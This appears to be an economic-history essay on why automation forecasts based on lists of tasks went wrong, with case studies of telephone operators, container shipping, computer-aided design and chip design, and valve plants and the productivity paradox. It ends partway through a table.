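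In 1917 AT&T's engineers predicted that large cities would need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. The estimates for smaller cities are not a direct test of this prediction. Nationally, the number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 140,000 in 1920 to nearly 190,000 in 1930, because people made more calls and most exchanges were still manual. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, counts about 342,000 operators in the middle of the century, fewer than 250,000 in 1960 and 40,000 in 1984. These figures probably include operators of private switchboards in hotels and offices, since Price's count for 1920 is also higher, at 178,000. By Price's count, the occupation kept growing for about thirty years after AT&T began to automate it.

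In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline might be nearly over. She did not expect any machine in the foreseeable future to handle all the kinds of calls that operators still dealt with, such as conference calls and requests for numbers. The Bell System installed its first permanent electronic switching system the next year. Baker had underestimated the machines, the opposite of Sullivan's mistake of expecting them to take over too soon.

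Feigenbaum and Gross found that the loss of operators' jobs did not reduce employment among young women who entered the labor market afterwards, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, they were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have stopped working or to be in lower-paid occupations.

### Why small towns waited

Manual switching became harder as an exchange grew. An exchange with N telephones has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 telephones and more than a billion for 45,000. Operators in large cities had to reach more of the switchboard, learn more exchange names and pass calls through more exchanges. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore assume that the cost of manual service rises with the square of the number of customers. On this assumption, an exchange with twice as many customers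 saves four times as much by automating, and automating small exchanges is not worthwhile until equipment gets better or cheaper.

AT&T converted large cities first. Of the 50 largest cities in 1910, 98 percent had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of smaller ones. More than 40 percent of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, which left many small exchanges to convert. Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when it switched to dial.

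Most pairs of customers never call each other, so costs probably did not rise as steeply as the square of the number of customers. Between 1902 and 1917, when nearly all exchanges were manual, the number of calls in the United States more than quadrupled, yet the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12. Costs in the largest cities could still have risen without showing in these national averages.

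The machines' early history doesn't fit this explanation well either. Small independent companies adopted them first, starting in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. In a small town, a company often had too few calls to justify paying a night operator, so a machine could be worth buying even though connecting the calls was easy. Market size explains the order in which AT&T converted its exchanges better than it explains adoption across the industry.

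Price puts more weight on wages, which rose steeply after the First World War, and on the Bell companies' belief that operators gave customers better service. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs did not automate sooner. This is evidence against local labor shortages as the cause, but a nationwide rise in wages would have affected all the cities at once, so their comparison could not have detected its effect.

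### Monopoly and regulation

AT&T faced little competition in most of its markets, and regulators limited its profits to a set return on its capital. Both could have weakened its reasons to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross respond that this kind of regulation encourages a company to spend on equipment instead of wages, because it can use the investment to justify higher prices. The regional companies often asked for higher rates when they introduced dial service. Monopoly also let AT&T spread fixed costs over more customers. Feigenbaum and Gross cite research finding that cement plants were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns if they had more competitors.

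Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. In Australia the change lasted from 1912 to 1991. State postal services ran both networks, so American regulation is unlikely to be the main reason the change took so long. Monopoly is harder to rule out as a cause, since the state services presumably also had few competitors. The independents used automatic switching while competing with Bell, which is some evidence that competition helped, although they mostly served small towns, where the change was simpler. Feigenbaum and Gross leave the effect of competition open, because nobody can observe how AT&T would have behaved with more rivals.

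### Technologies that needed little reorganization

Many technologies have spread without much reorganization. Farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly wherever it suited local conditions, and could keep farming much as before. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors rapidly adopted vaccines and antibiotics, with large benefits to public health, without having to change medical practice significantly. Households replaced washing by hand with automatic washers and dryers.

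Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the difference to how many other activities depend on the task. A household could buy a washing machine without changing how it cooked or cleaned, but AT&T could not install a dial exchange without changing its telephone numbers. Neither the size of the benefit, as vaccines show, nor the narrowness of the task separates the two groups. A task-substitution forecast could have been about right for a washing machine. Economists have since drawn a similar distinction for AI, between point solutions that fit into an existing process and system solutions that need a new one.

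Feigenbaum and Gross mention these examples only briefly and chose them knowing how adoption had gone, so the examples do not show how common such technologies are. They suggest judging tasks in advance by looking for bottlenecks, which switchboards had become in large cities. The US Internal Revenue Service had a similar problem by the 1960s, when the number of tax returns was growing too fast for manual processing. To use computers, it had to introduce a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from its branches to central offices.

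## Shipping containers, 1956 to 1990

Shipping lines, railroads, trucking firms, ports and dockworkers' unions all had to change what they did before containers could save much money, and each had to guess what the others would do. No one owned the whole freight system, whereas AT&T owned most of the system it had to change before it could automate its switchboards.

Container shipping began in April 1956, when the *Ideal-X*, a refitted tanker, sailed from Newark, New Jersey, to Houston with 58 aluminum truck bodies on its deck. Malcom McLean, who organized the voyage, ran a trucking business in North Carolina and wanted to avoid crowded highways. Much of what later writers say about McLean comes from *The Box*, a history by the economist Marc Levinson first published in 2006. In the book's opening chapter, *The World the Box Made*, Levinson (2016) argues that containers eventually made shipping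 so cheap that manufacturers could put factories far from their customers.

### Loading a ship by hand

Before containers, trucks and trains brought goods to the waterfront, where workers unloaded, counted and stored them until the ship arrived. Longshoremen, as Americans call dockworkers, then bundled the goods onto pallets for the ship's winches to lift into the hold. A second crew in the hold took each pallet apart and stowed every barrel, bag and coil of wire separately. They had to pack tightly, because cargo that shifted in a storm could make the ship unstable. At the destination, other longshoremen did all this in reverse. A review of Levinson's book in The New York Review of Books mentions a small ship whose 5,015 tons of cargo consisted of 194,582 separate items. Crews had to empty a ship before filling it, and a typical transatlantic cargo ship spent as much time in port as at sea.

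With containers, cranes took over the lifting. The first crane built for containers started work in January 1959 and could load a 20-ton box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times what a gang of longshoremen averaged. Packing moved inland, to the factory or to a warehouse where several small shippers shared a box. Bundling goods onto pallets and sorting them on the pier largely disappeared, and so did storing them in a dockside warehouse, because a locked container could stand outdoors. Containers also created new work, such as planning the order of moves so that a crane could load one box each time it unloaded another.

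According to Levinson, loading loose cargo onto a medium-sized ship in 1956 cost $5.83 a ton, while loading the *Ideal-X* cost 15.8 cents a ton, or 97 percent less. INFORMS's *The Box That Changed Our Lives* (2008) describes the $5.83 as an estimate, and the 15.8 cents comes from a single converted ship. Both figures cover only loading and exclude packing the boxes inland and the rest of the journey.

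For the rest of the journey, there is a cost breakdown from 1964 for a truckload of medicine going from Chicago to Nancy, in France. Port costs made up 48.7 percent of the total, the ocean voyage 24.4 percent, and transport on land the remainder. If containers had cut all the port costs by as much as they cut loading on the *Ideal-X*, the cost-share rule would give:

0.487 × 0.97 = 0.47, or 47 percent

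On a freight bill of $1,000, the shipper would save $470, or 47 percent. This is an upper limit, since port costs included more than loading, but it is far above the 1.8 percent calculated for electric motors from the coal bill. A forecaster who listed the tasks of moving freight in 1956 would have had good reason to expect a large effect soon.

### Changing everything around the box

McLean's engineers had to reinforce the truck bodies, fit the tanker with a new deck to hold them, and modify cranes to lift them. Later ships had vertical rails in the hold that guided each box into place, so nobody had to tie it down. One company could make these changes on its own, but it didn't control most of the others.

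Manhattan and Brooklyn had 283 working piers in the mid-1950s, most of them in dense neighborhoods with narrow streets. The piers had no room for thousands of containers or for the hundreds of trucks that met each ship. The shipping lines moved across the harbor to new terminals in New Jersey, and by 1970 New York City's docks handled a fiftieth of their 1960 tonnage. In Britain, London and Liverpool lost their lead to Tilbury and Felixstowe. Many established ports had been reluctant to spend money on an uncertain technology, so the lines often started at little-known ports and installed cranes at their own expense.

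At first each shipping line chose a box to suit its own cargo, cranes and local road rules, so it could not easily use another line's boxes and had to bring its own back empty. In 1961 US maritime officials settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, and offered construction subsidies only for container ships designed to carry boxes of those lengths. The International Standards Organization adopted the same lengths in 1964 but did not have a full set of standards, including the corner fittings that cranes grip, until 1970. Standard boxes made it worthwhile for leasing companies to stock many of them, so shippers could rent containers instead of buying them.

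Regulators treated ships, trucks and trains as separate industries. The Interstate Commerce Commission did not allow a trucking company to own a shipping line (Yee, 2015), so McLean needed elaborate legal and financial arrangements to get into shipping. American railroads were content to leave containers to the trucks, while in Europe eleven national railways formed a joint company in 1967 to carry them. Customs officers had to arrange to open sealed boxes inland instead of on the pier.

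Pricing was another obstacle. A shipper paid several companies, and the regulated price of each step depended on the type of goods. The Port of London planned a single charge for each container of a given size, which would let a shipping line quote one price from door to door. American shippers could not negotiate freely for lower rates until the United States deregulated trucking and railroads and passed the Shipping Act of 1984.

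The Vietnam War helped persuade people who doubted containers. American forces built up so quickly in 1965 that ships full of loose cargo overwhelmed the ports of Saigon and Da Nang. Military leaders were skeptical of containers at first, but by 1970 half of the military cargo on critical routes traveled in them. McLean's ships came back across the Pacific empty, so his company built a terminal in Japan and sold the space to exporters there.

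### Savings away from the dock

The British government had commissioned the consulting firm McKinsey to study containers before it spent public money on ports. In 1972 McKinsey reported on the first five years. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2016) collected its main figures in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*:

| Measure | 1965 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled per hour of dock labor | 1.7 tons | 30 tons |
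| European ports where ships loaded for Australia | 11 | 3 |
| Insurance, Australia–Europe trade | £0.24 a ton | £0.04 a ton |
| Cost of capital tied up in transit, Hamburg–Sydney | £2 a ton | £1 a ton |

Containers made insurance cheaper mainly by keeping thieves away from the goods. Theft had been so common on the New York piers that dockworkers joked that they earned twenty dollars a day plus all the Scotch they could carry home.

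The last row of the table depends on travel time. Goods took 70 days to travel between Europe and Australia before containers and 34 days afterwards. The average cargo was worth about £60 a ton, and its owner could have earned perhaps 15 percent a year on that money. The saving from 36 fewer days is therefore £60 × 0.15 × 36/365, or about 90 pence a ton. Slow loading tied up the owner's money, a cost that didn't correspond to any dockworker's task.

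Packaging brought larger savings in some trades. Goods in a locked box did not need heavy crates, and planners at New York's port estimated around 1966 that exporters would save an average of $12 a ton on packing materials. They estimated that shipping lines on the North Atlantic would save at least $8 a ton from pier to pier. If they were right, discarding crates mattered about as much as faster ships and cheaper loading.

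Manufacturers later divided production among countries. The New York Times' *The Container That Changed the World* (2006) repeats Levinson's example of Barbie dolls, which a factory in China could make with hair from Japan, plastics from Taiwan and colorants from the United States. Princeton Info's *Thinking Out of the Box* recounts that Los Angeles did well as a manufacturing center in the 1970s and 1980s, when many American industrial cities declined, because it had the country's busiest container port.

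### How much dock labor the ports needed

A forecaster working from a list of longshoremen's tasks would have correctly expected far fewer longshoremen, though the speed of the fall is less obvious. McKinsey's figures imply that an hour of labor at a container terminal moved almost eighteen times as much cargo as before. But in *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, Bridgman (2021) found that tons per hour across the whole Port of New York and New Jersey rose by only 38 percent between 1966 and 1970, and by 136 percent between 1966 and 1975. Longshoremen were still loading most of the cargo by hand. Containers carried 14 percent of the port's general cargo (goods other than bulk commodities such as oil and grain) in 1967 and 31 percent in 1970.

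INFORMS reports that the number of days longshoremen worked in Manhattan fell by 91 percent, from 1.4 million in 1963–64 to 127,000 in 1975–76. Machines caused only part of this drop. If Manhattan had kept its cargo and matched the whole port's 136 percent rise in productivity, it would still have needed about 590,000 days of work. Most of the remaining drop must have come from ships going to New Jersey instead.

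The unions expected to lose work and bargained for compensation. In 1960 West Coast employers agreed to pay members of the longshoremen's union in return for looser work rules. Both sides assumed that productivity would rise and that the workers should share the gains. Their agreement does not mention containers, which they regarded as a specialty of domestic routes such as the one to Hawaii. Productivity did rise, but the looser work rules turned out to be a minor reason. By 1988 a ton of cargo on the West Coast took 91 percent fewer hours of labor than in 1960. The two sides had to revise the terms long before then, increasing the payments in 1966 and adding a guaranteed income in 1972. In New York, from 1966, employers guaranteed enrolled longshoremen pay for at least 1,400 hours a year, whether or not there was work.

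These guarantees kept labor costs high after the work had gone. Bridgman's figures for New York and New Jersey, adjusted for the prices of goods, separate the effects:

| Period | Hours per ton | Wages per ton | Total labor cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | −27% | −22% | −11% |
| 1966–75 | −58% | −45% | −14% |
| 1960–88 | −85% | −64% | −31% |

A forecast of costs based on hours of work would have been badly wrong for at least twenty years. Bridgman attributes this to the fact that one union represented all the dockworkers on each coast, so a shipping line could not escape its terms by using another port. Employers phased out the payments as the workers entitled to them retired.

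### Freight rates and trade

Freight rates did not fall as the calculation for the medicine suggested they should. Hummels (2007) found in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization* that ocean shipping was not much cheaper, relative to the value of the goods, than it had been in the 1950s, because increases in fuel and other costs cancelled most of the gains from technology. Ocean rates rose between 1974 and 1984. Bridgman, using earlier records that few economists had noticed, found that transport added 10 percent to the cost of American imports in 1965 and 6.7 percent in 1973, but most of this drop came in 1965 and 1966, before containers were common in foreign trade. From 1966 to 1970, rates fell least for goods that fit into containers.

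Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller found that shipping containers had large effects on trade. They recorded the year in which each of 157 countries first used a container port or a rail terminal for containers; 122 of them did so between 1966 and 1983. They then followed trade in about 500 products from 1962 to 1990 to see whether it grew faster between two countries once both had containers. Among 22 industrial countries, trade was 1,240 percent higher after fifteen years than it would otherwise have been. Using the same method, they found that a regional trade agreement raised trade by 68 percent.

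It is hard to believe that containers alone caused the 1,240 percent increase. Governments may have built container ports because they expected trade to grow. In the sample of all 157 countries, trade was already growing faster between countries that would later adopt containers. For the industrial countries, the main analysis showed no such earlier growth, but some of the variations did. Bernhofen and colleagues also advise caution.

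Their second comparison is more convincing. It uses a 1968 list by German engineers of products suitable for containers. Between industrial countries that both had containers, trade in those products grew by 17.4 percent more over five years than trade in products that did not fit, such as heavy machinery. This comparison removes the effect of anything that made two countries trade more of everything. It also removes any benefits that containers brought to other goods, such as less crowded ports, so 17.4 percent may be too low. It could also be too high, because the Kennedy Round, an international agreement of 1967 to 1972, cut tariffs most on manufactured goods, which also fit best into containers. Bernhofen and colleagues allowed for changes that affected a product everywhere, but not for tariff cuts that applied only between certain countries.

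Trade could grow while ocean rates stayed the same, because those rates were only part of what shippers paid. On the route between Europe and Australia, shippers saved 20 pence a ton on insurance and about 90 pence on capital, which together equal 1.8 percent of the value of a ton of cargo worth £60. Bridgman assumes that exports rise by about 7 percent, relative to output, when the cost of trading falls by 1 percent. On that assumption, the two savings would have increased trade by around 13 percent. This is a rough figure for a single long route, but it is close to the 17.4 percent and far below the 1,240 percent.

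### Why the full effect took thirty years

Ports and shipping lines adopted containers quickly once they could use them abroad. In Britain, the share of suitable cargo shipped in containers rose from about 20 percent in 1967 to 80 percent in 1973. But Levinson dates the full effect on manufacturing to the mid-1980s, thirty years after the *Ideal-X*.

Several of the conditions for cheap freight came together only then. The shipping lines had learned to use much bigger ships. A ship built for 4,200 containers could move a ton of cargo for 40 percent less than one built for 3,000. The Shipping Act let shippers bargain, and the payments to dockworkers were ending. Manufacturers had to learn to rely on deliveries from distant suppliers and hold smaller stocks, and they needed computers to track the goods.

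Bridgman's figures fit this date. American goods exports grew by about a third relative to the output of goods in both 1967–73 and 1973–88. In the first period, tariffs fell by 5.6 percentage points and freight costs by only 0.3. In the second, tariffs fell by 3.3 points and freight costs by 2.4. Bridgman credits containers with much of the later fall in freight costs, but does not separate their effect from that of deregulation or of cheaper fuel in the 1980s. The estimates by Bernhofen and colleagues suggest an earlier start, because trade grew most in the first five years after two countries had adopted containers. They also show trade still growing unusually fast ten to fifteen years later, but these estimates are hard to accept as effects of containers alone.

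### What people expected at the time

Levinson told The New York Times that almost everybody involved with containers "got the story wrong" at some point. McLean did so twice. In the early 1970s the company built fast ships that could cross from Newark to Rotterdam in four and a half days, but the 1973 oil crisis made them too expensive to run. McLean later bought slow, economical ships for another company, U.S. Lines, just as fuel prices began to fall, and U.S. Lines collapsed in 1986. Other lines failed too, and Times Higher Education's *The cube that circled the entire globe* notes that profits were scarce even as container ships took over the market. McLean's mistakes were about oil rather than containers, so a better analysis of dock work would not have helped.

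Many transport analysts of the 1950s and early 1960s thought containers would suit only a few routes. New York's port planners also expected slow growth in foreign trade in a regional plan published in the early 1960s, although they had started building a container port in New Jersey years before. Around 1966 they made a new forecast. They examined the port's 1964 trade by product and country, judged which goods would suit containers, and estimated how much of the projected tonnage would switch. They predicted that containers would carry almost half of the port's general cargo by 1975. The share had reached 31 percent by 1970, so this forecast was probably about right or somewhat low.

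The planners were much less accurate about jobs. They noted that no regular longshoreman had yet been dismissed because of containers, and predicted steadier employment for dockworkers. The guaranteed wage gave many of them a steadier income, but their work was disappearing.

The planners' method worked for predicting containers' share of cargo because it needed only a list of existing goods. It was less suited to predicting the volume of trade. The planners allowed for some new trade but said it was difficult to estimate. Levinson found the same weakness in study after study from the 1960s. The forecasters extended existing trends in imports and exports and assumed that the cargo would gradually shift into containers.

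In the late 1950s, the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz considered how containers would affect New York's factories. He expected the factories to gain because they could ship goods to the South more cheaply than their competitors in New England and the Midwest. Instead, New York lost much of its manufacturing over the following decades. Levinson attributes a large part of this to the loss of the port, since being near the harbor had been a main reason to locate a factory in the city. Chinitz thought clothing, the region's largest manufacturing industry, would hardly be affected because freight was a small part of its costs. But if freight mattered so little, a clothing factory did not need to be in New York, or even in the United States.

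## Computers in design work, 1960 to 2010

Designing a product is more like research than loading ships or connecting calls is. Engineers start without knowing exactly how the design will turn out, and they spend much of their time finding out why something doesn't work. Computers began to change this work in the 1960s. In 1963 Ivan Sutherland, a graduate student at MIT, demonstrated Sketchpad, a program for drawing on a screen with a light pen. Car and aircraft companies soon had drawing systems of their own.

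### Drafters and their drawing boards

Drafters turn the designs of engineers and architects into technical drawings for factories and builders. On paper, a small revision could require redrawing a whole sheet. With computer-aided design (CAD), the drafter changed a few lines and printed the sheet again. At first this was almost pure task substitution, because the same people made the same drawings with a better tool.

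The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected CAD to slow the growth of drafting jobs. In *Occupational employment projections through 1995*, Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein (1983) put the number of drafters at 302,000 in 1982 and forecast between 309,000 and 327,000 for 1995. That was growth of 2 to 8 percent, compared with about 25 percent for employment as a whole. The bureau assumed a bigger saving of labor than these figures suggest, because it also expected the number of engineers to grow by 49 percent. If each engineer had still needed as much drafting as in 1982, the country would have needed about 450,000 drafters by 1995. The bureau's middle forecast of 318,000 was 29 percent below that.

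Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was less willing to give numbers. Its *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984) predicted that CAD would reduce demand for drafters unless companies did much more design work. Some companies did, and Tupperware had hired more drafters after buying a CAD system because the department could produce more. Employers also tended to retrain the drafters they had, which would support demand for some time. But the office pointed out that once engineers had terminals on their desks, they would have less reason to pass their drawings to a specialist.

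This seems to be what eventually happened. *Drafters*, an official career guide, reports that most drafters worked on computers by about 2004. In 2016 there were 207,700 drafters, 31 percent fewer than in 1982, according to CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Drafters*, which also notes that software now lets engineers and architects do many tasks they used to leave to drafters. The comparison is rough because officials revised the occupational categories in between, and a count from 2016 can't show whether the forecast for 1995 was right. Still, much of the drawing passed to another occupation, which no one could have predicted by asking only whether a computer could draw.

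Engineers benefited from the change, at least at first. As design became cheaper, companies did more of it and hired more engineers. Chrysler's managers planned to use the time they saved for tooling and product tests. One large aerospace company expected to eventually need up to a third fewer engineers and technical staff, but the Office of Technology Assessment treated aerospace as an extreme case.

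The office also criticized both the "engineering approach" to forecasting, in which analysts judged task by task whether equipment could replace people, and the economic approach, which used models of whole industries. Most employment forecasts assumed that the product would stay the same, and forecasters had trouble when a company changed its product and its production process together. Changes in who did which tasks also made the standard descriptions of occupations unreliable. The main objection to task-substitution forecasts was therefore already in a 1984 report to Congress, though the office had no better method and advised caution about any prediction.

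### The Boeing 777

Aircraft manufacturers used to build full-size mockups to find out whether pipes and wires would fit. One company that the Office of Technology Assessment studied had replaced its piping mockups with a CAD program. Skilled production workers had built the mockups, while engineers and technicians ran the CAD simulations. In the 1990s Boeing replaced mockups with CAD for a whole airliner, the 777.

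On Boeing aircraft before the 777, each department finished its part of the work and passed it to the next. Factory workers then found parts that collided or didn't fit, and engineers had to change the design, which cost far more than catching the problem on paper. *The Boeing 777* (Glende, 1997), by the program's chief engineer for systems, describes how the company tried to prevent this.

Engineers modeled every part as a solid object in CATIA, a three-dimensional design program, on about 2,200 workstations connected to eight mainframes. They began with a simple shape showing the space a part would need and immediately shared it with everyone else. As they added detail, other engineers assembled the parts on screen and checked for collisions and places a mechanic could not reach. Planners used the same models to design tools and program the cutting machines.

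Boeing also reorganized its staff into design teams, of which there were 238 at the peak. Each was led jointly by someone from engineering and someone from manufacturing. The teams included staff from purchasing, customer service and finance, and often from suppliers and airlines. A manufacturing specialist could now object to a part before Boeing had paid for the tools to make it.

Glende reports that the 777 program had 60 to 90 percent fewer design changes and problems with fit than the 767. Workers had to redo four or five of about 1,700 hydraulic lines on a typical 777, but would have had to redo hundreds on an aircraft designed on paper. A short case study, *Boeing 777*, reports that change requests fell from 6,000 to 600, a 90 percent drop that matches the top of Glende's range. Boeing spent more in advance on software, training and new procedures, but projected saving 15 to 20 percent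 on the program as a whole.

Drawing itself became more expensive. A digital model took about 60 percent more effort than the equivalent paper drawing, partly because engineers sometimes waited minutes for the computer to respond. If drawing had made up 5 percent of the program's cost, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cost-share rule would give:

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or a 3 percent increase

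A forecaster who compared only the two ways of drawing would have got the direction of the effect wrong, because the savings came from the factory, where people had less to correct.

Glende was judging a program that he had helped to run, and the saving was still a projection. Boeing had based its cost target on 300 aircraft and had delivered 95. The software's effect is also hard to separate from that of the teams, which Glende considered essential. Teams with paper drawings might have caught some of the same mistakes, though probably not hundreds of badly fitting pipes. In the new process, some suppliers couldn't use the digital models, and engineers sometimes spent many hours refining an installation and then had to start again because a requirement had arrived late. By 1997 faster computers and better software had cut the extra effort per model from 60 percent to less than 10 percent.

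### From drawing chips to describing them

Chip designers came to rely on computers more than aircraft designers did, because software eventually produced most of the detailed design. In 1984, the Office of Technology Assessment already regarded computers as necessary for designing integrated circuits, although teams at drawing boards could conceivably have done the same work much more slowly.

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Engineers worked out the circuit, and layout designers drew every transistor and wire by hand, at hundreds of times actual size. Other workers cut the shapes out of red plastic film with knives. The company then reduced the film photographically to make masks, the stencils used to print each layer of a chip onto silicon. People checked the drawings by eye. They had to know their factory's process well, because each factory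 had its own long list of rules for how narrow wires could be and how close together they could run.

Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox replaced these lists with a few simple rules in their 1980 textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*. They expressed every dimension as a multiple of one length, λ (lambda), which depended on how finely a factory could print. A metal wire had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ from its neighbor. In a factory where λ was 3 micrometers, the narrowest wire would be 9 micrometers wide. If λ later fell to 2 micrometers, the factory could shrink the same drawing and make that wire 6 micrometers wide.

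Chips designed this way were somewhat larger than chips that experts had fitted to one factory, but people who had never worked in a chip factory could design them. In 1979 Conway's group collected designs over a computer network from students at about a dozen universities and had a manufacturer make them on shared wafers. The students received their chips about a month later.

From the late 1980s, engineers increasingly left the detailed design of circuits to logic synthesis, software that turns a written description of what a circuit should do into a design for it. For example, an engineer might write that a counter returns to zero when someone presses reset, and otherwise adds one at each tick of the clock. The software converts this into logical equations, simplifies them, and picks suitable gates (small circuits that perform operations such as AND and OR) from a library of ready-made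 ones. It then estimates whether every signal will arrive before the next tick, and substitutes faster gates where a signal would be late. Other programs position the gates and connect them.

By then nobody needed to cut film, and few engineers drew gates one at a time except in the parts of a chip where speed or space mattered most. Engineers could now produce circuits much faster than they could check them. Verification, the work of checking that a design does what its designers intended, became a profession of its own. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Verification engineers therefore write programs that simulate the chip on carefully chosen cases, or prove mathematically that some kinds of error can't occur. A missed mistake can be very expensive. In 1994 Intel set aside $475 million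 to replace Pentium processors that occasionally divided numbers incorrectly.

By the 2000s, engineers commonly estimated that verification took more than half of the effort on a large chip. A 1971 list of a chip designer's tasks would have included checking the drawings only as a small item at the end. A forecaster could have used that list to predict the end of film cutting, but predicting that checking would become most of the work would have required thinking about what happens when circuits become cheap to produce while mistakes stay expensive.

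Companies could also specialize, since designers no longer had to work beside the factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, founded in 1987, is a foundry, which means it makes only chips designed by other companies. Nvidia, founded in 1993, designed chips without owning a factory, and in 2009 the processor company AMD spun off its factories. Software was only one cause of this specialization. The cost of a new factory was rising steeply, and that alone gave smaller firms a good reason to share one.

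### Whether better computers sped up progress

Engineers used computers to design chips, and better chips gave them better computers for designing the next ones. This loop wasn't strong enough to make progress accelerate, at least by the industry's best-known measure. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a regularity called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that a doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

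Clancy explains in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the number of researchers is estimated as the industry's research spending divided by a researcher's wage, which is how many researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is the growth rate of chip density divided by that number. Over 45 years, the growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers grew to 18 times its starting level, so productivity fell by about 94 percent, or roughly 6 percent a year.

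Automation may have kept the pace steady when it would otherwise have slowed. If better tools let each researcher do five times as much in the 2010s as in 1971, then 18 times as many researchers did 18 × 5 = 90 times as much work for each doubling. Without the tools, the industry would have needed 90 times as many researchers or had to accept slower progress. The factor of five is invented, because there was no chip industry without computers to compare against. The Office of Technology Assessment reported something similar for jet engines. A manager at Pratt & Whitney said in 1983 that designing an engine took about as long as it had in 1956, but that the engines had become far more complex.

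Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that growth in the American economy also stayed fairly stable during decades of automation. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating additional tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as they did. By this account, automation was necessary for steady growth. The estimate depends on knowing when machines took over each task. Jones and Tonetti got those dates by asking an AI research tool, a step they call heroic.

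They attribute the lack of acceleration to the tasks that people still do. Even with a perfect layout program, engineers would have to decide what a chip should do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix. Computers do this extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

One objection to the chip figures is that researchers also worked on other improvements, such as power use and reliability, so some of the 18-fold increase in their number went to those. Clancy accepts this but doubts that it explains much of the increase. Research would have stayed as productive only if the share of effort devoted to density had fallen from 100 percent in 1970 to about 5 percent in 2015. If the share had fallen by half, doubling density would still have taken nine times as many researchers.

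Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the use of percentages. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as they had been at the start, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. An early version of the study found a 25-fold increase in researchers, which means each one was adding over a million times as much density as a researcher in the early 1970s. That does not seem like a decline. Clancy replies that standard growth models already allow for this. In those models, a fixed amount of research, counting both equipment and people, yields a fixed number of new ideas. But equipment improves as the economy grows, so the same number of researchers should sustain the same percentage growth. In the chip industry they could not, even though their equipment was improving exceptionally fast.

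The doubling was also partly planned. From the 1990s, chipmakers published joint roadmaps that set targets for each generation, so that suppliers would have the equipment ready. A company gains little from developing a transistor before the machines to print it exist. The shared schedule could explain why the pace was so regular and why better tools didn't increase it. But if the schedule was fixed, better tools should have let the industry meet it with fewer people, and it needed many more.

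The most serious objection seems to be that density depends mainly on how finely a factory can print, which is a problem for physicists, chemists and makers of optical equipment. Logic synthesis helped engineers use the additional transistors but did not make them smaller. The figures from Bloom and colleagues are therefore evidence about the whole loop from computers to better computers, and only weak evidence about design software in particular. The chip industry was not unusual, either. Research on corn yields grew between 6-fold and more than 20-fold, depending on what counts as research, while yields rose at a steady rate. In cotton and wheat, though, constant research was enough to keep yields growing at the same pace for long periods.

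### Valve plants and the productivity paradox

By the 1980s American companies had spent heavily on computers, yet national productivity was growing slowly. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists called this the productivity paradox. Growth picked up in the mid-1990s and slowed again about ten years later. David tried to explain the delay by comparing computers with the electric dynamo, while others studied how companies used the machines.

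*How Does Information Technology Really Affect Productivity?* (Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, 2007) compared valve plants that bought computer-controlled machines with valve plants that didn't. Valves suit this comparison because many plants make them in similar ways. The new machines shortened every stage of production, including setup for a different valve. Plants that bought them also moved from long runs of standard valves to small batches of customized ones, sought more skilled workers and introduced new personnel practices. British valve plants had nearly the same gains in efficiency.

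A new machine can change what a plant makes by shortening setup time. If setup takes four hours and each valve then takes six minutes, the total time per valve is 8.4 minutes in a batch of 100 and 30 minutes in a batch of ten. If a new machine cuts setup to half an hour, the total falls to 6.3 minutes per valve in the larger batch and 9 in the smaller. A forecaster looking at the plant's existing batches of 100 would predict a 25 percent saving in time. The plant's managers would notice that they could now accept orders for ten valves, which had been too expensive to make.

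Managers could also divide the work in different ways. On early computer-controlled machine tools, one person usually wrote the program and another ran the machine. Later models made it easy for the operator to do both. The Office of Technology Assessment cites German researchers who compared two factories with similar automated systems, one with three types of job and the other with five. A forecaster could not have predicted how many kinds of worker the factories would hire, or how skilled they would be, even from an accurate list of the remaining tasks.

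Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for the same pattern across industries in a 2002 study of about 300 large American companies. Companies with more computers also tended to have more educated workers and leave more decisions to teams. Companies that combined all three were more productive than the separate effects would suggest. But the economists surveyed how the companies organized their work only once, near the end of the period, so they could not tell whether the reorganization followed the computers. Well-run companies may have been more likely to do all three, and more productive anyway.

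If companies must reorganize to benefit from computers, the cost can distort productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that companies pay people to redesign processes and train staff, but national accounts mostly don't record the result as an investment. The hours count as input, but the asset they produce is missing from output, so productivity looks lower than it is. When companies later earn a return on that asset, the whole return looks like productivity growth.

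Take a company with 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of output a year. For two years ten of them work on a new process instead, and from the fourth year the company produces 120 units:

| Year | Workers on the redesign | Recorded output | Output counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
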